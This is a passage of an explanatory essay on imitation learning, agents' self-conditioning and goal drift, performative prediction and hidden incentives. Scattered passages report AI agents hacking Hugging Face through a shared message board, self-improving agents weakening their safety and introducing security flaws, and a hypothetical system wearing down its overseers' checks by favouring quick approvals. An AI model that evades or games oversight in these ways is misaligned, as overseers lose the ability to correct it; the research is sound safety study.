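R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R. The formula doesn't include the task's length, T, so length makes no difference if the total reward is capped, as in a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win. If every step earns a reward, R and the shortfall both grow with T, but only in proportion.

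The proof limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than at a single step, and that limit does not rise with the run's length. In the earlier example, this would be like halving the error rate to 0.0005 when the task doubles to 200 steps. The expected number of bad steps would then be 9.7, about twice the figure for 100 steps.

This result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation. The learner must also use shared parameters for all steps, so that what it learns at one point helps at another. If it learns each step separately, quadratic growth can return when every step earns a reward. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the task's length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and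 an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

Foster and colleagues also found that under their conditions, DAgger-style corrections bring no general improvement over plain demonstrations. They still expect such corrections to help in practice, where a learner often cannot represent the expert exactly, but they consider existing assumptions too coarse to explain when they do.

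All this protects a system that acts much like a competent expert in a world that works as it did during the demonstrations. This is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because people would want it to do things no expert has done.

In some physical tasks, errors compound much faster than quadratically. A program that chooses words or chess moves can match an expert exactly, but one that chooses a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some tasks of this kind, the error in use is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data. For example, if a deviation grew by 10% a step, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

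Small errors can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. In the proof, the demonstrations don't reveal which of two systems the learner is controlling. The expert for each system keeps that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. A smooth and predictable policy that does copy the expert destabilises one of the two systems, and its small errors then grow. In a simulation built on this idea, taking random actions or no action did worse than the learned policies at first, but better in the end.

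Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this exponential growth in errors. A robot can commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or use a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help, because they show what to do after a deviation. But if the system being controlled is itself unstable, errors will grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only by observing the expert.

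### A record full of mistakes

A language-model agent carries out a task over many turns, and its earlier outputs stay in its *context*, the text it reads before producing the next one. Its mistakes can therefore change its inputs even if nothing in the outside world has changed. This can also happen across several agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board while hacking the AI company Hugging Face, so one agent's messages became other agents' inputs.

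*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

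Even if a model's accuracy per step stays constant, its chance of finishing a task without error falls as the task gets longer. If it gets each step right with probability p and a single error ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. But the models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even though the researchers marked each turn only on whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

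To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to control how many answers in it were wrong. With a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long but correct record almost perfectly, yet still got worse when the record contained errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more mistakes.

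Qwen3 models that reason before they answer resisted the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct results may have weakened the tendency to continue the text, or that removing old reasoning from the record helps. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also reduced the effect, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

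The running total is an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents, and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages depend on the researchers' own judgment, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which steps were correct in such tasks.

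### Holding on to a goal

An agent can also continue its own past behaviour when it should be doing something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal, in a simulated investment firm. They told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but to pursue profit until it reached a target. It then had to notice that it had reached the target, invest in low-emission companies and sell the others.

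All four models they tested drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested in the wrong companies in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old holdings. Failing to sell was also the more common fault in the other models.

The experiments suggest that the agents drifted because they copied the pattern of their own past behaviour, more than because the original instruction was far from the current decision. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one repeated word fragment of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues treat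 the result as only suggestive.

Newer models resist drift better, but most of those tested struggled to recover from drift that an older model had begun. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told newer models to maximise profit in the same simulation, while messages pressed them to care about emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models barely drifted over 30 quarters. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

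The newer models had a much lower error rate, but several still recovered poorly from errors. A test that starts with a clean record measures only the error rate. Unclear instructions probably caused some of the poor recovery, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only after the researchers said explicitly that the agent must use its entire budget, including the shares it already held.

A drifted record inherited from another model is not strictly self-induced. Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own records. They let the models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the original instruction to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited record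 depends heavily on the task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well today's strongest systems recover.

### Two copies in conversation

A system can lead itself into an unfamiliar situation without making any apparent error. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes what happened when copies of the model talked to each other. It calls one result a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An *attractor* is a state that a process tends to move towards from many starting points. Jake Eaton, interviewing Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, said that after enough turns, two Claudes seem to converge in a feedback loop on something that sounds like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

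One plausible explanation is that the model leans slightly towards warm or reflective language. A human user would normally change the subject or ask for something practical, but another copy of the model shares this tendency and reinforces it. Each reply might seem reasonable given the one before, so checking replies individually could miss where the conversation was going. The same might happen if copies of a superintelligence reviewed each other's plans and shared a tendency with more serious consequences than a drift into mysticism.

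### Agents that keep their own lessons

Developers can clear a context and start again, but this is harder with an agent that stores lessons from its work, writes its own tools or changes its own instructions, because the effects of one task carry over into the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience and found that some became less safe. Safe behaviour sometimes weakened as memories accumulated, and agents sometimes introduced security flaws through tools they had made or reused. Even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, were affected.

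In the health service, such a system might save a note that the ministry had approved a plan based on a two-page summary. It would then send short summaries more often, which would give officials less to object to. After a few years, its memory would contain hundreds of accurate notes about quick approvals and hardly any about objections, which would look like good evidence that short summaries are enough. If developers later retrained the model on these records, the habit could become part of the model itself.

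This complicates the claim in *AGI and lock-in* that a system could preserve its goals for millions of years. A system might keep its written goals intact while its memories and tools change how it acts on them. It could compare its current behaviour with that of a protected early copy, but the copy would lack information about later conditions and might flag sensible adaptations as readily as harmful ones. Developers would have to test the system with its memory and tools in place, and repeat the tests as these changed, because testing the underlying model with an empty memory would not show how the system's memories affect its behaviour.

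## Can retraining keep up with a world that reacts to the model?

When a model's data shift, its developers usually retrain it on newer data. This works well if the shift came from outside and has ended. If the model caused the shift, the retrained version may cause another, leaving developers to fit each version to conditions the previous one produced. Repeated retraining could converge on a model that suits the conditions it creates, or it could continue indefinitely without converging.

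Economists asked a similar question about public forecasts long before machine learning. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as well as Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can influence people and still be correct.

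Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win a share p of the vote, and some of her supporters stay at home as a result, so that she wins 0.6 − 0.2p. If he announces 60%, she gets 48%, but if he announces 50%, she gets 50%. An accurate forecast like this always exists if the result changes continuously with the announcement. The result can't be below 0% when he announces 0%, or above 100% when he announces 100%, so the announcement and the result must match somewhere from 0% to 100%. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that forecast, and the pollster may not know how voters will react.

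### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, restated the problem for machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable settings, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss on a data point z, such as a loan applicant's record and whether the applicant repaid. The *distribution map* D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying that model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

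PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the model's predictions and the data it faces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model fits the data it produces better than any other model would fit those same data, so retraining it on them gives the same model back.

The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the model receives a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μX is the bias the coin would have without the forecast and εθX is the forecast's effect. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

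Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A developer who studied the coin before any model was in use would choose θ = 0.2, and the model would forecast a 70% chance of heads when X is +1. Once the model is in use, the true chance rises to 74%. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24, which raises the true chance to 74.8%, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. Each round closes four-fifths of the gap between θ and 0.25, at which point the forecast and the true chance are both 75%.

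That model is stable, but it doesn't have the lowest loss:

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | True chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | about 0.183 |

The optimal model has a lower average loss than the stable model, even though its forecast is exaggerated. Average squared error has two parts, one from the coin's own randomness and one from the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The stable model has no gap, so its whole loss of 0.1875 comes from randomness. The optimal model's gap adds 0.0044, but its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. This reduces the randomness part to 0.1789, for a total loss of 0.1833.

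A developer who checked the optimal model's record would see that it overstates the chance of heads, and would probably correct it. One round of retraining would lower θ to 0.267 and raise the loss to 0.186. Further rounds would bring the model back to the stable point, where the loss is even higher.

The lower loss might not make people better off. Suppose a bank's interest rates affect who defaults. If the bank minimised its prediction error in the way the optimal model does, it might push some borrowers towards near-certain default, because a near-certain default is easy to predict. This example does not show whether learning methods actually find and exploit such effects.

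Stability is also much easier to confirm than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can test whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting the resulting data and checking that no other model fits them better. To confirm that the model is optimal, the developer has to know how well every other model would have done on the data its own deployment would have produced.

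### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, retraining settled because the coin reacted only mildly. The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* says how mild a reaction has to be, using three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move. If the settings of two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
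- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change.
- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum curvature. The loss, plotted against θ, has to be shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere.

Retraining finds the bottom of the bowl for the current data, and new data move that bottom by tilting the bowl. A larger β lets the same change in the data tilt the bowl more, while a larger γ makes the bowl steeper, so the same tilt moves the bottom less. Together, the three limits mean that if two deployed models differ by some amount, the models retrained on the resulting data differ by at most ε × β/γ times that amount.

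If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, and every round brings the model closer to a single stable point, wherever it starts. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.99, ten rounds are guaranteed to shrink it by only about a tenth, so a model that will eventually settle can still remain far from its stable point for years.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. Without the bowl shape, for example, retraining can alternate forever between the two ends of the allowed range, however small ε is.

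In their simplest example of failure, the reaction changes abruptly. Suppose a health agency publishes a number θ between 0 and 1 as the chance of an epidemic. If θ is at least 1/2, the authorities close the schools and no epidemic occurs. If θ is lower, they do nothing and the epidemic happens. The agency publishes 1, sees no epidemic and changes its forecast to 0. An epidemic follows, so it goes back to 1, and it keeps alternating between the two. Each forecast is the best fit to the latest data but has a loss of 1, the worst possible. No stable forecast exists, and the optimal forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25.

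Where a stable point does exist, another of their theorems limits its distance from the optimum:

distance between stable and optimal θ ≤ 2 × L × ε / γ

L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The bound is reassuring if ε is small, because when a model hardly affects its data, accounting for the effect can't improve it much.

### Settling at the worst point

A stable model can also be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an example in which the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ² and the data z respond to the model's parameter θ as z = εθ.

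Suppose a bus company runs θ units of service and faces demand z, and its profit is the negative of the loss. Its fleet can provide at most 4 units of service. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, demand is always three-quarters of the service, and the profit is service × demand − service²/2.

At full service, demand is 3 and the profit is 12 − 8 = 4, the most the company can actually earn. The company's planning model takes demand as given, and the most profitable service for a demand of 3 is 3, with an expected profit of 4.5. When the company cuts service to 3, demand falls to 2.25, and the actual profit is 2.25. Updated with the new demand, the model recommends service of 2.25, which earns about 1.27. Further updates keep shrinking service and profit toward zero. Zero service is the only stable point, since demand is also zero when no buses run, and it is the least profitable amount of service.

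In this example, the stable point is the worst one whenever ε is above γ/(2β), and retraining converges to it whenever ε is below γ/β. With the bus company's numbers, both conditions hold for every sensitivity between 0.5 and 1. Retraining can therefore be guaranteed to converge and still end at the worst point. The distance bound does not help either, because it only limits the gap between the stable and optimal amounts of service to 6 units, and the whole range is 4 units wide.

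The company's mistake was to treat demand as fixed. Miller and colleagues propose that a learner first estimate the distribution map, then choose the model that would do best given its effect on the data. If ε is below γ/(2β), and the way the reaction varies between models meets a further condition, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so standard search methods can find its lowest point. For some simple kinds of reaction, the risk is bowl-shaped however strong the reaction is.

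Estimating the reaction generally requires deploying different models and watching what happens. A bus company can do this by varying its timetable for a few months, but a government can't easily try five ways of reorganising its health service and go back to the original after each. A superintelligence might simulate the alternatives, but it would have to predict how people respond to arrangements that have never existed.

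### Calibration without insight

The theorems on retraining assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the world, but many real decisions use cutoffs. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. If the help works, two students with nearly identical forecasts can have quite different chances of graduating, and no finite ε describes the jump. Recent papers show that a learner can handle such jumps if it can choose at random between several models.

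Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use no-regret algorithms, which DAgger also needs. These algorithms eventually match the best single model in hindsight, even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing each model. The guarantee also holds when the world reacts to the model, because that can be no worse than facing such an adversary. Without assuming anything about how people react, Farina and Perdomo proved that if a developer keeps all the models from T rounds and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T, where regret is the algorithm's total excess loss over the best single model.

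Suppose the agency in the epidemic example fits each forecast to all past outcomes instead of only the latest. Its forecasts are then 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Its loss approaches 0.25, whereas the alternating forecasts had a loss of 1 every time.

Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once ε × β/γ exceeds 1, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as a class of fixed-point problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. A stable mixture is easy to find because it has to meet a weaker condition.

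But a stable mixture can be as bad as a stable model. If the bus company based its service on average past demand, the service would shrink much more slowly but still approach zero. Farina and Perdomo leave open what conditions would make stable points optimal as well. Also, "best in hindsight" here refers only to how other models would have done on the data that history produced, and ignores the different history that each of them would have created.

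Perdomo found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness when he returned to the question from 1954. If forecasts influence only outcomes, and not who turns up or what their records look like, a learner can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The method again chooses at random among forecasting rules produced by an online algorithm, and it works even where the reaction to forecasts has sudden jumps.

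He then constructed a case in which such forecasts are nearly worthless. An event's true chance is one percentage point above the published forecast when that forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. No single number is correct, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average. Each event is then close to a coin toss, so the average squared error is about 1/4, the worst that any forecast can do here. If the forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Always saying 100% would give the same error, because the event would happen 99% of the time.

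The calibrated forecasts keep the event at even odds, when a different forecast would make it almost certain or almost impossible. An auditor who compared the forecasts with events would find nothing wrong, and might conclude that the forecaster had no effect on them. Squared error also gives no reason to prefer making the event almost certain to making it almost impossible, even if the event is a war. How a system would choose among several nearly self-consistent forecasts is a separate problem.

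### Worlds that remember

All of this except a late extension by Farina and Perdomo assumes that the world reacts only to the current model. Under a fixed distribution map, deploying the same model in two different years produces the same data, whatever came before. This assumption fits the health ministry poorly, because its officials lost their skills over fifteen years.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a *transition map*, which gives the next distribution from both the current one and the deployed model. In one example, some groups of loan applicants adjust to the bank's latest rule, while others, who get the news later, are still responding to older rules. The data can therefore keep shifting for years after the bank stops changing its model.

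In another of their examples, the population moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its eventual response in each period. If that fraction is a tenth per year, only 10% of a model's eventual effect appears in a one-year trial, and about a third is still to come after ten years. Developers who measured the population's sensitivity in the one-year trial would underestimate it by a factor of ten.

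Memory also makes retraining less likely to settle. Brown and colleagues show this with a single number y, which the model tries to predict by publishing θ. The model retrains each round by setting θ to the last observed y. Without memory, the world might respond with y = 1 + εθ. With memory, the response is:

new y = 1 + ε × (old y) + ε × θ

For the squared loss used here, γ/β is 1, so without memory retraining settles for any ε below 1. With ε = 0.6 and a starting value of 1, the outcomes are 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and so on, approaching 2.5. With memory, they are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit. Because θ equals the old y, the world in effect reacts to the same number twice, so retraining settles only if ε is below 0.5.

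In this example, y would settle at a finite value if the developers left any one version of the model in place. The runaway growth comes from the combination of the model's lasting effects on the world and the developers' repeated updates. With ε = 0.6, waiting for the world to settle before each update would not prevent this growth, because each new version would then start from the full effect of the last one.

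Brown and colleagues proved that if ε is small enough, ordinary retraining converges to a *stable pair*, meaning a model and a distribution that each reproduce the other. Waiting between updates also works under similar conditions. It can reduce retraining when some groups respond late, but it leaves an outdated model in use for longer.

Farina and Perdomo's extension to worlds with memory needs no limit on ε. Its no-regret guarantee holds even if the data depend arbitrarily on the entire history of deployments. But the guarantee can hold while the world keeps getting worse, as long as no fixed model would have predicted the decline better.

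### An agent that changes the rules it acts under

Unlike a model that only predicts, a long-lived agent plans ahead and acts in sequence, and its earlier actions determine which situations it meets later. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies the case where both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another depend on the agent's policy. Trivedi and colleagues call this dependence endogenous non-stationarity. A policy is stable if it earns the most reward possible in the world it has created, assuming that world stays fixed.

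Mandal and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show that such a policy can miss an easy gain. If the agent takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise, a yields a reward of 1/2 − εq and b yields 1/2 + εq. Action a could be resting a field and b planting it, since more rest makes planting yield more. With ε = 0.2, an agent that rests the field a quarter of the time gets 0.45 when resting and 0.55 when planting, for an average of 0.525. Retraining on these rewards favours planting every time, because planting yields more. Once the agent never rests the field, both actions yield only 0.5, so that policy is stable.

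Consulting the health ministry might work like resting the field. Each consultation takes time, and on any given day the system gets more done by asking for a quick approval. But the consultations give officials a reason to keep their own statisticians, who improve later plans. A system retrained on last year's results would learn that consultations are slow, but might not learn that they help keep those statisticians in place.

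The paper also proves that retraining can settle in this setting, if the developers add a penalty that rewards the policy for spreading its time more evenly over states and actions. The strength λ of the penalty has to satisfy:

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − g)⁴

S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transition probabilities, and g is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. An agent with a long horizon has a g close to 1, which makes the required penalty λ very large. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. With ten states, both sensitivities at 0.01 and g = 0.99, λ has to be about 20 billion. The total reward is at most 100 if the reward at each step is at most 1, so the penalty would far outweigh the task's rewards.

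The formula is a sufficient condition, so retraining may well settle with a much weaker penalty. But the formula gives no useful assurance about an agent that plans decades ahead, even one that affects the world only slightly.

Later work has relaxed other limits of the theory. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the result from small lists of states to very large state spaces with a linear structure, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers worlds that adjust slowly to a new policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that all the earlier methods reach only stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and aims for the optimal one instead.

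### What carries over to a superintelligence

The guarantees for retraining fail when sensitivity (ε) is high, and a more powerful system plausibly has higher sensitivity. This is an inference, since none of these papers measures ε for a powerful system. A small change in how a hospital's readmission model ranks patients alters a few follow-up visits, while a change of the same size in a system that directs a country's medical research could decide which diseases become treatable.

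However, a system can transform the world and still have low sensitivity, because ε measures how much the worlds created by different versions of the system would differ from each other, not how far those worlds are from the original training data. If every version of a superintelligence would replace hospitals with the same network of home treatment, the distribution map would be nearly flat. One round of retraining in the new world might then be enough, though the first version would still have to work in that world without having trained for it.

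The assumption that the distribution map stays fixed is harder to justify. If AI brings a century of progress in a decade, a system retrained once a year faces about ten years' worth of change between updates, some of it caused by other systems. The models with memory fit this situation better, but their guarantees are weaker or require a small ε. Most of the theorems also require a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not have.

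The theory also assumes the loss is known. Retraining can correct only errors that raise the measured loss, and developers have no accurate measure of whether a system's dispositions are still good. Suppose they score the health service's system on whether the ministry approves its plans. After fifteen years, the ministry approves every plan, so retraining on its decisions has no errors to correct. By this measure, the system is stable and optimal, even though the ministry's approval is no longer a check on it.

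Redwood Research hypothesized in 2026 that a system's alignment drifts if developers repeatedly modify it while relying on unreliable measures of alignment. One way this could happen is through changes too small to notice. If each update weakens a disposition by one point, and a comparison with the previous version detects only losses of five points or more, thirty updates can remove thirty points without failing a test. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the loss by the fifth update, but the original becomes a poor standard once the system's conditions have changed.

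Drift could also come from biased scoring. If evaluators give higher scores to plans that look well supervised, each round of training favours the appearance of supervision, whether or not anyone is checking.

This is still a hypothesis, and the theorems on performative prediction don't imply it. Random errors in a measure make training less efficient, but they don't by themselves favour worse dispositions over better ones. Drift builds up only if the errors are biased in the same direction from round to round, or if the measure misses small losses that most updates cause. Even if an accurate measure took too many resources to use at every update, it could limit the damage if developers used it often enough to catch the drift while they could still reverse it.

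## When does a system gain by changing its world?

In the coin example, the model with the lowest loss exaggerated its forecasts because this made the coin easier to predict, but retraining always moved away from that model, so the learning method didn't find the available gain. Krueger and colleagues were the first to study what happens when a change in the learning method exposes such a gain, and their vocabulary helps distinguish these cases.

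An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

A model would score better if it memorised the test answers, so it has an incentive to do so. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. A recommender's incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers can stay hidden in a similar way. If the recommender learns from one visit at a time, its feedback includes whether it predicted this reader's click but not who comes back next week.

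Hiding an incentive can be a good way to control behaviour, but it depends on details of training that developers may have chosen for other reasons. If they don't know the incentive is there, they can reveal it by making a harmless-looking change, such as a new way to tune the learning rate. Watching the system's behaviour may not show whether an incentive has been revealed, because a learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive if the model is too small, it has too little experience, it is unlucky, or some other behaviour raises the score more. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

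### Two numbers to predict

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, and the loss is the squared error. The learner receives no information about either number in advance, so its best prediction for both is 0.

However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number's variance falls to zero at the next step, so a prediction of 0 for it will then be exactly right. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but removes the first number's variance at the next step. If that variance is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average loss of 2 per step, where the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and slightly more than 0.5 for the second has an average loss of about 1.25, although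 it predicts the second number less accurately.

Ordinary training doesn't find this. It adjusts each prediction using the slope of the current step's loss, and the previous step has already fixed the first number's current variance. Training therefore always pushes the second prediction back towards 0.

### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

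| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent an extra 1/2 now, whatever it did on the previous step, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, one that always defects earns −1/2, and one that alternates averages −1/4.

If an agent multiplies the next step's reward by a discount factor g, cooperating earns more discounted reward than defecting when g is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set g to zero, which trains the agent to maximize only the current step's reward. Such a *myopic* agent should always defect.

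In this test, defecting is the behaviour the designers want. Cooperating stands for giving up some performance now to create easier conditions later, as a recommender would if it annoyed difficult readers until they left. An agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. With ordinary training, agents almost never failed, and learners also passed the prediction test.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

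The results changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, a method that tunes a learner's settings while it trains. It works in rounds:

1. Several learners train in parallel for an interval of T steps, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. The algorithm scores every learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both what they have learned and their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.
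4. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random and starts the next interval.

Krueger and colleagues added population-based training only to tune the learning rate. They left the loss and the rewards unchanged, and each learner's own updates remained myopic. Even so, large populations often failed both tests.

Suppose the interval T is 10 steps, and most agents in the game keep defecting while one happens to keep cooperating. The algorithm scores the agents by their reward on the last step of the interval, when the cooperator earns 0 and the defectors earn −1/2, so it copies the cooperator. Each agent's own updates still push it towards defecting, but frequent copying can outweigh them. Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent.

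The algorithm copies whatever scores well, and agents whose earlier moves improved their present conditions tend to score well, so the process can favor those moves even though no part of it plans ahead.

This explanation doesn't work when T is 1, because the algorithm then scores agents on a single step, just as their own updates do. Cooperation still persisted. The paper illustrates why with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, until one of them switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over a second agent. On the next step, the second agent earns 1/2, because its own previous move was to cooperate, but the original defector now earns −1/2. From the third step on, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so the algorithm starts to overwrite the defectors with cooperators, and after a few more steps all five cooperate again. (The paper has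 the two defectors replacing each other in a repeating cycle, which doesn't match its own payoffs, but cooperation survives either way.)

Selection at every step can thus protect cooperation that is already common. It would not help a lone cooperator among defectors, because the cooperator would earn −1 on its first cooperative move and be eliminated first.

### Failure without a population

Krueger and colleagues suspected two separate mechanisms. Population-based training can reward results over a longer period than the learners' own updates do, and it can pick up a correlation between an agent's current move and its previous one. They tested each mechanism without the other.

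A test of the longer period's effect replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The agents then cooperated only if T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period was the cause.

Another experiment tested the correlation by using *Q-learning* with no outer procedure. The agent kept an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picked the action with the higher average, but acted at random 10% of the time. It was as myopic as before, yet it failed in three of five runs, cooperating in roughly 80% to 90% of steps.

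The averages mislead the agent because it tends to repeat its moves, so it credits its current cooperation with reward that came from its past cooperation. If it had cooperated on the previous move half the time, whatever its current move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and it would correctly defect. But if the previous move matches the current one in a fraction m of cases, for both actions, defecting averages 1/2 − m and cooperating averages m − 1, so cooperating looks better when m exceeds 3/4. At m = 0.9, defecting averages −0.4 and cooperating averages −0.1.

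Q-learning was less fragile than the three failures in five suggest, since 10 of all 30 runs failed. To produce any failures, the researchers had to give the agent an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and start it as though it had just cooperated. Without such help, it always learned to defect. When it did fail, however, it kept cooperating even in runs of 50,000 steps. Setting the discount factor to zero evidently does not guarantee myopic behaviour, although this experiment gives little reason to think that such failures are common.

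### The simulated recommender

The third experiment used the toy news service in which ten types of reader typically dwindled to one. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, readers of the current type become more interested in its topic. Their loyalty to the service also changes in proportion to how much the article interests them. A small neural network learns to predict their clicks.

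The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared ordinary training with population-based training that copied the more accurate learners every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the readership and its interests shifted faster, and those interests ended up further from where they started.

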